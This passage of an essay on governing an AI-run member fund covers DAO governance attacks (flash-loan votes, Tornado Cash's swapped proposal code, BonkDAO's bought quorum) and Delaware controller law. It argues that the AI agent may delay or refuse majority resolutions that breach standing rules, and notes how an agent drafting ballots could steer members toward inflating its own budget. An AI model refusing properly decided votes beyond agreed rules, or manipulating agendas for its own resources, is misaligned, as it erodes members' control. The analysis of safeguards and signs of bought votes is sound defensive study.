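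The majority loses time, even on changes unrelated to the complaint. A holder of a tenth of the stETH could freeze every change, perhaps to help a competitor or to extract a concession, but would have to leave Lido to do it. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* describes a further risk for some objectors. Customers already in the withdrawal queue can add their claims to the protest, but if a rage quit follows, those claims stay locked for another 60 to 180 days. A delay, which takes only 1 percent of the stETH, is much easier to cause.

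The fund could adapt the idea for outsiders who rent space in its warehouse. If tenants with 10 percent of the stored goods object to a sale, the agent would delay it until they had moved out. The agent should still carry out unrelated resolutions. Lido has to delay those too, but only because so many of its software changes could affect its customers' money.

### When one shareholder controls the company

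Company law has dealt with self-serving majorities for longer than any other field, because a single shareholder can hold a majority of the votes. That shareholder chooses the board and can have the company buy an asset from them for more than it is worth.

In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), Justice Gary Traynor explained that all shareholders may vote in their own interest, but a controlling shareholder who uses that control over the company's decisions owes a fiduciary duty of loyalty to the company and its minority shareholders. This is a legal duty not to profit at their expense. If minority shareholders sue over a deal with the controller, the court starts with the "entire fairness" standard, which requires the controller to prove that both the price and the process were fair.

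Controllers looked for ways to avoid that test, because such lawsuits are expensive and hard to get dismissed early. They could seek approval from a committee of independent directors or from a majority of the minority shareholders. For years, either approval only shifted the burden of proof to the person suing. In 2014 the court ruled that a buyout with both approvals would get the lenient "business judgment" test, which presumes that directors acted loyally. In its 2024 *Match* decision, it required both approvals for that test to apply to other deals that give a controller a special benefit.

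The Delaware General Assembly reversed much of *Match* with *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (March 2025), known as SB 21. Under the act, a controller usually needs only one of the two approvals.

| Who approved the deal | After *Match* (2024) | SB 21, most deals | SB 21, buyouts that take the company private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | Controller must prove fairness | Deal must be fair | Deal must be fair |
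| Committee or minority, but not both | Person suing must prove unfairness | Controller is protected | Deal must be fair |
| Both | Lenient test | Controller is protected | Controller is protected |

SB 21 also narrowed the definition of a controller. Someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now counts as a controller only if they have at least a third of the voting power, plus enough managerial authority that the two together amount to majority control.

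Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the act. He claimed that the company had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset linked to a wind project, at a price of $117 million. A committee had approved the deal, and the minority had not voted on it. Rutledge argued that SB 21 unconstitutionally took power away from the Court of Chancery, which hears such cases, and wiped out claims that already existed. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in February 2026. It reasoned that Chancery still hears these claims and checks whether the approvals were proper, and that the legislature may change the standards it applies. (The court did not decide whether the price was fair.)

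SB 21 also covers past deals, except those already in court by February 17, 2025. Changing Delaware's company law takes a two-thirds vote in each house, and the bill passed 20 to 0 in the Senate and 32 to 7 in the House. The two-thirds requirement did little to protect minority shareholders, who had no vote in the legislature.

A controller also has duties when it is only voting. In *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a controller may not harm the company or the minority through its votes, whether intentionally or by gross negligence. Edward Lampert, the controller, had removed directors and changed the company's bylaws to stop a liquidation he thought harmful. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's summary, *Delaware Court of Chancery* (2024), the court accepted those votes but found his later buyout of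 the minority unfair. SB 21 has since ruled out damages against controllers for carelessness, but they remain liable for disloyalty.

The fund can borrow the idea of separately counting the votes of members who have no personal interest in a proposal. Suppose a member with 40,000 units wants the fund to buy her building for $1 million. She and the holders of 5,000 other units vote yes, and the holders of 15,000 vote no. The purchase passes with 75 percent of the vote, but without her units it would fail by 15,000 to 5,000.

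A standing rule could make that second result decisive whenever a resolution pays some voters and not others. The majority would lose some good deals, because holders of 10,000 units could hold out for a better price. The seller could also cheat by putting units in friends' names, so the agent would need to know who actually owns them.

### Solend, where one voter was the majority

Solend is a lending service on the Solana blockchain. In June 2022 one borrower had supplied 95 percent of the deposits in its main pool of SOL, Solana's currency, and borrowed $108 million against them. If SOL fell from about $32 to $22.30, Solend's software would automatically sell about $21 million of the collateral. The developers feared that the sale would crash the market and leave Solend with bad debts. They could not reach the borrower, who was anonymous.

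On June 19 they proposed special terms for anyone with over 20 percent of the borrowing. The proposal would also let their company, Solend Labs, temporarily take over "the whale's account" (quoted in Nelson, 2022, *Solana DeFi platform votes to control whale account via 'emergency powers'*) and then sell the collateral privately. Voting lasted about six hours. Blockworks' *Solana Lending Protocol Faces Governance Conundrum* reports a result of more than 1.15 million votes to 30,101, with over a million from a single account. Turnout was 1.13 percent and the quorum was 1 percent, so the vote would have been invalid without that account.

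After a public outcry, the developers held a second vote the next day to cancel the first. It passed by 1,480,264 to 3,535, and the wallet that had decided the first vote again cast about 90 percent of the votes (Knight and Nelson, 2022, *Solana DeFi platform votes to reverse ’emergency powers’*). Rooter, Solend's pseudonymous co-founder, said the team had asked this voter to take part but had not told them how to vote (Nelson, 2022, *Binance saves Solana’s second-biggest DeFi lender from liquidation*).

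A third vote limited every account's borrowing to $50 million. Blockworks' *Solend Imposes Account Borrow Limit, Underscoring Challenge of DAO Governance* reported that the limit would start at $120 million and fall gradually. This was better than the takeover because the borrower had time to comply and kept control of the account. By then the exchange Binance had passed on a message. The borrower began moving loans elsewhere, and Solend Labs never seized anything.

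The danger was real, and a lender may reasonably protect its other customers from one huge loan. But if the price had collapsed on the first night, an obedient agent would have taken over the account under a mandate that lasted one day. A higher quorum or a veto for borrowers would have helped, but not a two-thirds threshold, since the vote was 97.5 percent in favor.

### Juno, where everyone else stood to gain

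Juno is a blockchain that gave its first tokens free to holders of another token, with a cap of 50,000 per person or organization. In October 2021, users discovered that someone had collected about 2.5 million tokens from about 50 addresses. *Fixing Centralization From Gamed Stakedrop* (2021), a first proposal against this holder, won only 7 percent and narrowly missed the quorum.

In March 2022 Juno's founding developers tried again. *Correcting the gamed stakedrop* (Juno, 2022) proposed leaving the holder with 50,000 tokens and warned that the account already held half the votes needed for a quorum. The vote was 40.85 percent yes, 33.76 percent no, 3.59 percent "no with veto" (a vote that marks a proposal as harmful), and 21.79 percent abstaining.

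The holder, a business called CCN, had meanwhile claimed that it managed the tokens for clients. The new facts led at least one supporter, the network operator Polkachu, to change its vote, as it explained in *Change Vote to "No With Veto" on Juno Prop 16*. The developers then argued instead that CCN was an exchange, and that exchanges had never been eligible for the free tokens. CCN offered to split the tokens equally with the DAO, and later to distribute them to its clients under an independent auditor's supervision. Blockworks' *Juno’s DAO Votes To Confiscate $35M in Tokens From Whale* reported that voters rejected both offers by wide margins.

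Juno's *Unity Proposal* (2022) took everything, including the 50,000. It passed on April 29 with 71.23 percent in favor, 17.43 percent against and 11.26 percent abstaining. Excluding abstentions, support rose from 52 percent in March to 80 percent. A two-thirds rule would have blocked the March proposal but not this harsher one.

Writing as junowhale (2022), CCN objected in *The detailed reasons we voted No on Prop20* that it was not an exchange and that voters were acting as a court without a neutral judge. The other holders would profit if the DAO destroyed the tokens, because their own would become scarcer. This objection is serious, and counting disinterested voters separately can't answer it, because almost nobody else was disinterested. The developers also had a fair point, since the cap was in the rules from the start. Whether CCN had broken those rules was a question of fact about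 what an organization in Japan did with its clients' money, and a vote is a bad way to settle that.

The seizure went wrong on May 4, when the new software moved about 3 million tokens, then worth $36 million, to an address that nobody controlled. A developer told CoinDesk, as quoted in Nairametrics' *Typo moves 36 million in seized Juno tokens to wrong wallet* (2022), that he had pasted the right address for his colleagues with an unlabeled transaction code just below it. They copied the code instead. Juno's *Vertias Proposal Upgrade* (2022), a proposal to repair the mistake, passed with 97.47 percent in favor. It called the wrong address a "placeholder" and declared the funds safe, which was true only because Juno's voters could rewrite the ledger again.

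### What the agent should do with an oppressive vote

Suppose that in April the members vote, by 25,000 units to 12,000, to cancel the 4,000 units of a member named Dana. They accuse her of obtaining the units by fraud. The vote met the quorum and nobody cheated in the count. The agent controls the register of units, so the cancellation will happen only if the agent carries it out.

If the rules allow cancellation for fraud after a hearing, and Dana had one, the agent should obey even if it thinks the penalty is harsh. The members decided in advance that someone else would judge such cases.

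If the rules don't cover the situation, the agent should first delay for a short, fixed period and tell Dana and the other members why. A day was enough for Solend's voters to reverse themselves, and a few days' checking might have caught Juno's wrong address. But delaying indefinitely would amount to refusing, so the agent has to use the time to get a ruling. The fund's rules could name an arbitrator to make it. Otherwise an officer could ask a court for instructions, much as trustees do when their duties are unclear.

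While the arbitrator decides, the agent could prevent Dana from selling the disputed units but let her keep their votes and payouts. She could still vote in July, and the fund could still recover the units if she did commit fraud. The majority would have to wait and pay the arbitrator's fee. Losing voters could abuse the procedure by contesting every result, so the agent should use it only when a resolution takes units, votes or money from particular members.

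If the rules forbid any vote from cancelling a member's units, the agent should refuse to carry out the resolution. The resolution followed the procedure for ordinary business, but cancelling units isn't ordinary business. The agent should also refuse a plainly unlawful instruction. Under the third *Restatement of Agency*, an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, and an agent who wrongs an outsider is liable even if the principal ordered the act. For an AI system, that liability would probably fall on the people who run it, so they would have their own reasons to want it to refuse.

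When the agent refuses, it should say so, give its reasons, and leave the members free to change the rule by the proper procedure or replace the agent. It should not pretend to comply, hide the register, or campaign against the majority. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly allows the model to decline as a conscientious objector but not to deceive or sabotage the people it works for.

### Whether refusal overrides the members

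The obvious objection is that a machine blocked a decision made by a thousand people. The usual reply is that the agent is enforcing an earlier decision by the same people. They agreed to protect each other's units before anyone knew who would be unpopular, and they chose a procedure for changing that agreement, so a majority that ignores that procedure is breaking its own agreement.

This reply is weaker for a group whose units are traded than for a club with stable membership. Many of April's holders may never have voted on the protective rule, and the founders may have written it before there were any members. Still, everyone who bought units could have read the rule first. Dana may have paid more for her units because of it, and the buyers who now want to cancel her units have the same protection for their own.

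A deeper objection, from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, is that people disagree about what rights require just as they disagree about policy. Someone has to decide, and Waldron doubts that a few judges have a better claim to do so than the voters or their representatives. An AI agent has a worse claim than a judge. A protected right to "fair treatment" would let the agent block almost anything by calling it unfair, while a rule that "no vote may cancel a member's units" would leave it little to interpret.

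Waldron's objection also has less force when the majority takes away votes. John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that judges should above all keep the political process open, because voters can't correct a process that has shut them out. If 25,000 units can cancel Dana's 4,000 today, they can cancel the other 8,000 opposing units next, and later votes would reflect only what the remaining members want. An agent that refuses to cancel opposing units protects the procedure that gives the majority its authority.

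So the agent's power to refuse should cover a short list of specific rights, and an arbitrator should settle any doubt about what they mean. Members should be able to amend the list by a large majority after a long notice period, but no majority should be able to take away a particular member's units or votes without that member's consent or an arbitrator's finding of fraud. Juno's holders voted 80 percent in favor of confiscation, so an amendment rule based on votes alone would not have protected CCN.

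## When a few large holders control the vote

One wallet cast about 90 percent of the votes in Solend's second ballot. That case was extreme, but in most DAOs a handful of accounts could decide an ordinary proposal, and in many a single account could supply the whole quorum.

### How few accounts it takes

In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) measured 54 DAOs as of October 5, 2026. Their sample was every organization on the voting website Tally whose token they could match to market data. Most of their figures concern delegated votes, including votes that holders delegated to themselves.

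| Measure | Median DAO | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 4.3% | Average votes cast on up to 20 recent proposals, as a share of all tokens |
| Largest delegate | 42% | Share of delegated votes, not of all tokens |
| Ten largest delegates | 98% | Share of delegated votes |
| Delegates who together hold half | 2 | Half of delegated votes |
| Delegates needed for a quorum | 1 | Only the 38 DAOs where delegated votes can reach the quorum |

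In 24 of those 38 DAOs, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone, though others could still outvote that delegate. In another 11 DAOs, all the delegated votes combined fell short of the quorum, so nothing could pass until more holders delegated. The turnout figure is a little low because the total includes tokens that normally can't vote, such as those in a DAO's own treasury.

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses data from September 2025 to study 48 DAOs with large treasuries, counting holders as well as delegates. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. Three-quarters of the DAOs required holders to register tokens before voting, and on average holders had registered only 21 percent of the tokens in circulation.

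These are counts of accounts, not people. An exchange's wallet looks like one very large holder but contains the tokens of thousands of customers, and exchanges held more than 10 percent of the tokens in circulation in the average DAO. Counting accounts can also hide a large holder, as at Juno, where one business collected its tokens through about 50 addresses. Control can also be more concentrated than ownership. A service called Convex locks up tokens of the exchange Curve for its customers, who keep most of the income and give up the votes. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex controlled 53 percent of Curve's voting power.

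The number of holders who make up a majority also depends on whether one counts the votes people could cast or the votes they do cast. According to *Fairness in Token Delegation*, in June 2025 it took 13 delegates to reach half of the delegated votes at Compound, 16 at Uniswap, and only one at ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses. An earlier study that Pahari and colleagues cite found that, on average, three voters made up the majority of votes actually cast in Compound.

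### The price of control

Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens that trade at $1 each, and a treasury of $25 million. Holders of 8 million tokens usually vote, and the quorum is 4 million. An attacker proposes that the DAO send its treasury to an account the attacker controls.

If nobody notices, 4 million tokens are enough. If all the usual voters turn up and vote no, the attacker needs just over 8 million, which cost about $8 million at the current price. Buying so many would push the price up, but the attacker can sell them again afterwards. The attacker's gain is

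*T* − *N* × (*b* − *s*)

Here *T* is the treasury, *N* the number of tokens, *b* the attacker's average purchase price, and *s* the average resale price. If the attacker buys at $1.25 and sells at $0.50 after the theft, control costs 8 million × $0.75 = $6 million, and the attacker gains $19 million.

| How the attacker gets 8 million votes | Money needed at the start | Final cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
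| Buys at $1 and never resells | $8 million | $8 million | $17 million |
| Buys at $1.25 and resells at $0.50 | $10 million | $6 million | $19 million |
| Borrows for a week at 20 percent a year | Collateral, returned later | About $31,000 | Almost $25 million |
| Pays holders 5 cents a vote | $400,000 | $400,000 | $24.6 million |

Borrowing is so cheap because the attacker owes tokens, not dollars, and so doesn't lose money when the token's price crashes. But it is hard to find enough tokens to borrow. In the average DAO that Pahari and colleagues studied, lending services and decentralized exchanges together held only 3.5 percent of the tokens in circulation.

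Companies have the same problem, which lawyers call empty voting. In 2004 the hedge fund Perry Capital bought almost 10 percent of Mylan, a drug company that planned to take over another, King. Perry also owned King shares and had hedged its Mylan shares against a fall in price, so it could gain by voting for Mylan to overpay for King.

Vote buying works because a small holder's vote almost never decides the result. A holder of 1,000 tokens would lose $250 if the treasury disappeared, but selling their vote is very unlikely to cause that, so an offer of $50 looks worth taking. If enough holders accept, together they lose far more than they receive.

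A higher quorum is a poor defense. With a quorum of 25 million tokens, buying enough votes would cost as much as the treasury holds, but the usual turnout is 8 million, so the DAO could hardly pass anything. The attacker could also still profit by reselling the tokens. Limiting how much money one vote can move, say to $500,000, works better against buyers, but not against someone who can borrow the votes for $31,000. The cheapest defense is probably to make sure holders hear about the proposal in time. If a warning brings out holders with 20 million tokens to vote no, the attacker needs 20 million too.

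### Customers' deposits at Steem

Steem is a blockchain for a social network. Twenty operators, called witnesses, run it. Token holders elect them by voting with locked-up tokens. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called Tron, bought Steemit, the company behind the network. Steemit owned about a fifth of all tokens and had promised not to vote with them.

The witnesses doubted that Sun would keep the promise, so later that month they changed the software to freeze Steemit's tokens. On March 2 the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex locked up tokens their customers had deposited and voted for Sun's candidates. Each voter could vote for up to 30 candidates at full weight, which let the largest bloc fill every seat. The new witnesses then released the frozen tokens.

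After an outcry, Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes. Changpeng Zhao, who ran Binance, explained that it had taken the vote for a routine upgrade. Many users left on March 20 for Hive, a copy of the network that omitted Steemit's tokens. (Sun had a grievance too, since the witnesses had frozen property that he had lawfully bought.)

Counting votes by an earlier snapshot, a record of holdings at a past moment, would have stopped the exchanges. Their customers' tokens were not locked up when the dispute began, so they would have carried no votes. Hive makes newly locked tokens wait 30 days before they can vote, which has much the same effect.

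Pahari and colleagues found that no DAO in their sample that makes voters lock their tokens had been attacked by someone who bought votes, because the attacker would have to hold the tokens while their price fell. Locking alone did not protect Steem, which locked tokens for up to 13 weeks, because the exchanges locked their customers' tokens and the customers bore the risk.

Exchanges could do this elsewhere. In 2022 Binance registered to vote with its customers' Uniswap tokens, then withdrew after public anger and called the registration a mistake. Lido requires no registration, and Pahari and colleagues report that Binance is its largest token holder, with enough tokens to guarantee the result of a vote.

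### A majority borrowed for one transaction

Beanstalk issued a digital coin that it tried to keep at a dollar. Its emergency procedure let a proposal take effect at once if it was at least a day old and had the support of two-thirds of the voting power. On April 16, 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to take Beanstalk's assets, alongside another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. The next day the attacker did the following in a single transaction:

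1. borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower repays them within the same transaction
2. exchanged the money for tokens that carried votes once deposited with Beanstalk
3. deposited them, which gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the voting power
4. voted, triggered the emergency procedure, and took the assets
5. repaid the loans.

*Governance Takeovers*, by the security company Blockaid, puts the amount at roughly $182 million. The attacker kept less than half of that after unwinding the trades and repaying the loans.

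A snapshot from any earlier moment would have stopped the attack, because the attacker held the borrowed tokens only during that transaction. Beanstalk's one-day wait didn't help because it came before the decisive votes. Members could read the proposal during that day but couldn't see that it was about to win, so a timelock has to come after the vote. Some groups are still vulnerable to borrowed votes. Blockaid reports that in 2026 an attacker took over a DAO called Unicly with votes borrowed for a single block, the batch of transactions a blockchain adds at one time.

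### Replaced code at Tornado Cash

In May 2023, Tornado Cash voters approved an attacker's proposal in a genuine vote. The attacker had described the proposal's code as using the same logic as an earlier proposal that members had accepted, but had added one function that let the attacker delete the code. After the vote, the attacker deleted it and put different code at the same address. When the attacker executed the proposal, Tornado Cash ran the new code, which gave the attacker's accounts 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 for all the legitimate voters combined.

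The attacker withdrew tokens that members had locked up for voting, then passed another proposal that returned control to the members within a week. The security firm Neodyme calls this a backdoored proposal and lists it among the classic attacks on DAOs.

A snapshot would not have helped, because honest members cast the votes. A reviewer who compared the code with the earlier proposal line by line would have found the added function, which had no innocent purpose. The voting software could also have stored a fingerprint of the code during the vote and blocked any code that didn't match it. (Ethereum restricted the deletion of code in 2024, so this exact trick no longer works there.) An AI agent can run both checks on every proposal, and it should repeat the fingerprint check just before execution.

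### A narrow win at Compound

In July 2024 a large holder known as Humpy, who led a group called the Golden Boys, asked Compound's DAO to put 499,000 COMP, then worth about $24 million, into an investment product that the group ran. Holders had turned down smaller requests, but they passed this one, Proposal 289, on July 28 by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

According to the security firm Sigma Prime, only 57 of the roughly 290,000 addresses that held COMP voted. The grant would also have made the Golden Boys the DAO's largest voting delegate, making later votes much easier to win. During the timelock, the two sides compromised. Humpy's side canceled the proposal, and Compound agreed to work on sharing some of its profits with holders who locked up their tokens.

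Most of the usual safeguards would have done little here. Compound already counted votes from a snapshot, but the group had bought its tokens well before the vote. The code matched its description. Comparing the value of the winning votes with the grant would not have revealed a problem either, because the votes were worth more, about $33 million. But the voters kept those tokens, so the comparison overstates what control cost them. The timelock did help by giving the losing side two days to negotiate.

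A veto council could have stopped the transfer outright, but it would have had to decide whether the transfer, approved by a 52 percent majority, was a raid or an investment decision that the minority disliked. Members could reasonably disagree about that.

### The sale of BonkDAO's treasury

Blockaid counted at least seven takeovers between June 9 and August 6, 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million. BonkDAO, which manages a treasury for the cryptocurrency BONK, lost most of that money and lacked nearly every safeguard.

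On June 30 someone submitted a proposal called "Sowellian BonkDAO". QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) describes it as a reform plan with an instruction underneath to send 4.43 trillion BONK, worth about $20 million, to the submitter's wallet. Halborn, another security firm, reports that the proposal also promised to reward yes voters.

On July 4 and 5, a second wallet gathered about 882 billion BONK at a cost of around $4.4 million. The quorum was 1 percent of the supply, or just under 880 billion. The vote closed on July 6 at 882.4 billion to 0.7 billion, and the treasury's money was transferred out in the same transaction. Rekt's *BonkDAO*, an anonymous account of the takeover, reports that seven wallets voted, out of 18,000 members, and that the attacker had borrowed part of the stake.

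The attacker then took back the tokens used to vote, which Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) values at $4.09 million. Rekt reports that the voting wallet began selling about an hour after the vote. So the attacker needed about $4 million for a few days and recovered nearly all of it.

A snapshot on June 30 would have excluded the tokens bought in July. But a patient attacker could have bought them in June, so BonkDAO also needed a timelock. QuillAudits recommends a timelock of one to three days on any treasury payment, plus a second approval by a committee.

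A delay is useful only if someone can act during it, as another takeover showed that August. Each investment vault at Term Finance, a lending service, had its own voting token, but almost no depositors had claimed any. Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* reports that an attacker spent about $951 on one vault's tokens on August 17. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) calculates that this bought nearly 91 percent of the votes. On August 23 the attacker used votes bought this way to empty six vaults of about $8.5 million. BlockSec found that nobody could cancel a proposal, but Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum based DeFi Lending Protocol Term Finance Suffers Setback* mentions a seven-day timelock and a depositor veto. If depositors had a veto, they didn't use it in time.

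### Signs of a bought vote

Suppose the fund's members vote in July to pay $3 million from the reserve to a company called Northgate for "regional development". The resolution passes by 24,000 units to 11,000 and expressly sets aside the rule about safe assets. One holder bought 18,000 of the winning units in the ten days before voting opened. The count is correct, nobody has broken a rule, and the two-day timelock is running.

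The agent can't see the buyer's motives, but it can look for signs that earlier takeovers left:

- Most of the winning units changed hands shortly before the vote, or are on loan.
- The money goes to a recipient that the group has never paid, as at BonkDAO.
- The resolution pays out more than it cost to obtain the winning votes.
- The instructions do something that the description leaves out, or nobody discussed the proposal beforehand.
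- The proposal or the deciding votes appear when others have little time to respond. The researcher Spreek, quoted in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*, linked a last-minute ballot in October 2026 to wallets funded through Tornado Cash.
- The resolution makes the next vote easier to win, for example by creating new units or removing a veto. In June 2026 an attacker bought just over half of the 16,384 tokens of a DAO called Token of Power and had it create 10 billion more.
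- The winners sell or return their units as soon as the vote closes.

The size of a holding alone should not be on the list. If the agent raised an alarm whenever one account could supply the quorum, it would raise one in most of the DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues could measure.

Even good signs produce many false alarms, because takeovers are rare. Suppose one vote in 500 is a takeover, and the agent flags any vote with at least three signs. Suppose this catches 95 percent of takeovers and also flags 2 percent of honest votes. In 5,000 votes there would be 10 takeovers, of which the agent would flag 9 or 10, and 4,990 honest votes, of which it would flag about 100. So more than nine out of ten flagged votes would be honest. (These rates are guesses, and a fund should replace them with its own experience.)

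This many false alarms can be acceptable if the agent delays flagged resolutions but unacceptable if it refuses to carry them out. If delaying an honest resolution by a week costs $5,000, then 100 false alarms cost $500,000, while stopping nine takeovers of $3 million each saves $27 million. But if the agent refused to carry out every flagged resolution, and each honest one was worth $300,000 to the members, the 100 false alarms would cost $30 million, more than the takeovers would have.

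Attackers will read this list too, and they can respond by buying earlier, spreading their units over many accounts, and writing forum posts that look like a discussion. Each of these takes time or money, and an attacker who buys months ahead risks a fall in the price. The agent will still miss some patient attackers, so it shouldn't treat a vote as proven honest just because it shows none of the signs.

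### What a large holder is entitled to

In a fund with one vote per unit, a member with 30,000 units who votes to lower the fund's fees is supposed to have far more influence than a member with 30. The large holder also has the most to lose if the fund does badly. Winning does not by itself make the vote suspicious.

The agent should look at how the winner benefits. Lower fees benefit every unit equally. But if the Northgate buyer secretly owns Northgate, the buyer receives $3 million while the buyer's own units lose 18 percent of that amount, or $540,000, in value. The buyer makes a profit of $2.46 million at the other members' expense. A larger stake weakens this motive but doesn't remove it, since even a holder of 90 percent of the fund would gain $300,000.

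Founders and developers often hold many votes for ordinary reasons, and they may know the project best. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs, which found that in 7.54 percent of them, contributors such as developers and administrators had enough votes on average to decide matters alone. But the survey also cites evidence that managers of DAO proposals traded on inside information and earned 9.5 percent more than the market. So a resolution that treats every unit equally can still enrich someone who knew about it first.

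A rule change can look like capture when it isn't. Abracadabra, a DAO behind a failed dollar coin, voted in October 2026 to shut down. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the controversial proposal passed on its second attempt, after the quorum had been cut from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000. An attacker would want the same cut, but a declining group whose members have stopped voting may have no other way to close. An agent serving such a group should check whether the cut followed the rules in force at the time and whether the shutdown would pay all holders alike.

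The Compound vote is harder to classify. Humpy's group had risked its own money for months, and large investors in ordinary companies also press for changes that other owners dislike. But the grant would have given the people who voted for it control of the DAO's tokens, and potentially of the votes attached to them. That is a good reason to delay and ask who benefits, but not to declare the vote void.

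### Before and after the vote closes

The agent can do the most good while voting is still open. BonkDAO's transfer instruction was public for six days. Earlier in 2026, Hypernative reports, someone proposed replacing the code of hyUSD, an almost inactive token on the Reserve platform, with code that nobody had checked or discussed. The development team received an alert and warned the community on Telegram, and holders gathered enough votes to defeat the proposal. The attacker gave up within 24 hours. Hypernative sells the alert system, so it had reason to pick a success. Faridi (2026) reports in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* that Binance's monitoring also caught a suspicious proposal with less than 48 hours left. That proposal threatened a treasury of about $1.2 million.

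In the Northgate case, the agent should notify all 1,000 members as soon as the proposal appears. The notice should give facts that anyone can check: the resolution would pay $3 million to a company the fund has never paid, and nobody has disclosed who owns that company. When someone buys the 18,000 units, the agent should report that too. It should not call the buyer a thief or tell members how to vote, because most of its alarms will be false. A large holder with a good explanation can then give it before the vote closes.

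To delay a payment after the vote, the agent needs a rule that the members adopted in advance. The rule could let it hold a flagged payment above a set amount once, for up to seven days. During that time, a small panel of people whom the members elected earlier would either release the payment or order a second vote. ForkLog's *Who Governs the Bots?*, an opinion piece, predicts that DAOs will divide the work this way, with AI flagging anomalies in treasury proposals and people keeping the veto. If the panel does nothing, the payment should also go to a second vote, because an attacker could otherwise win by bribing or distracting a few people.

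The second vote would count only units that members had held since before the proposal appeared. If everyone voted as before, the Northgate payment would fail by 11,000 to 6,000. This rule is unfair to an honest recent buyer, who paid full price but can't vote on a large payment, so the fund should use it only for flagged payments. The rule wouldn't stop an attacker who bought the units months earlier. The separate count of members without a personal interest could stop that attacker, but only if the fund knows who owns Northgate.

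The members could also forbid paid votes and votes cast with borrowed units. That would make the agent's job much simpler, because it could ask the arbitrator to disqualify those units instead of arguing that a valid vote looks wrong.

Without any such rules, the agent should proceed as with the vote to cancel Dana's units: delay briefly, tell the members why, and get a ruling from a court or arbitrator. The delay is justified because a payment to a thief can't be undone, and paying an honest recipient late does little harm. If the ruling finds fraud, the agent should refuse to pay. Otherwise it has to pay, even if it still suspects the buyer, because suspicion alone doesn't invalidate a vote.

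Stopping a takeover later is much more disruptive. In *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, White describes an attacker who spent $20,200 on tokens of a blockchain called Neutron and won control of applications that held $9.5 million. The operators of Neutron and the connected Cosmos Hub network shut down both networks, and Cosmos Hub's operators moved the attacker's tokens to a wallet that several of them controlled. That saved most of the money, but everyone else who used Cosmos Hub lost access for about 24 hours because of a vote they had no part in.

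## The agent's own power over the voters

The fund's agent can influence a vote without owning any units. If it drafts the ballot, summarizes the proposals and chooses the date of a special vote, it helps shape the decision it is supposed to follow, even if it never lies to anyone.

### Take it or leave it

Suppose the members vote on the agent's yearly budget for computing and outside advice. The median member wants $50,000. Only the agent can propose a budget, and it wants as much as it can get. If the members reject its proposal, the budget stays at $20,000. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analyzed this kind of control over which proposals reach the ballot in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*.

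If members dislike a budget that is too large exactly as much as one that is too small by the same amount, the drafter can pass anything below 2*m* − *q*, where *m* is the median member's favorite budget and *q* is the fallback, the budget that applies if the vote fails. Here, a failed vote leaves the median member $30,000 below her favorite. A budget of $80,000 would be $30,000 above it, so she prefers $79,000 to a failed vote. So does everyone who wants a larger budget than she does, and together they form a majority.

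| Budget if the members vote no | Highest budget the agent can pass |
|---|---|
| $0 | Just under $100,000 |
| $20,000 | Just under $80,000 |
| $40,000 | Just under $60,000 |
| $50,000 or more | No increase |

The worse the outcome if a proposal fails, the more its drafter can get voters to approve. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement they will approve. Members can therefore be better off if they let the agent spend some money without asking. If it could spend $40,000 this way, the agent could get at most $60,000 in total, which is much closer to what the median member wants.

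The drafter doesn't have to be greedy. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe their service deserves more money. An AI agent prompted to maximize growth, as DAO-AI was, could reach the same conclusion about its own budget. The model assumes that everyone votes and that the drafter knows what the members want. But an agent that forecasts votes knows something about what they want, and it can allow for error. If it thinks the median member's preferred budget could be as low as $45,000, it can still safely ask for just under $70,000.

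School budgets in Oregon offer some evidence. Voters had to approve local school spending above a legal base, which depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and was often zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let districts keep at least the previous year's budget if voters rejected a new one. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited school boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a return to the base.

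In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback. The fund's agent has more control than the proposer in that model because it also runs the fund between votes. It could postpone repairs to the warehouse until a "no" vote looked disastrous, or ask for money in the week after a flood. The standing rules should therefore fix the fallback, for example at the last budget the members approved, and the ballot should state what happens if the proposal fails.

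### Rival options and repeated ballots

The drafter's advantage disappears if members can add their own options. Suppose one member proposes $60,000 in place of the agent's $79,000. The median member and everyone who wants less would prefer $60,000, so it would win. A proposal of $50,000 would then beat $60,000, and no other amount would beat $50,000.

The voting method has to let that option win. Suppose 40 percent of the votes go to $79,000, 35 percent to $50,000 and 25 percent to $20,000. If the option with the most votes wins, the agent gets $79,000, although the other 60 percent would rather have $50,000. Members should rank the options so that they can be compared in pairs.

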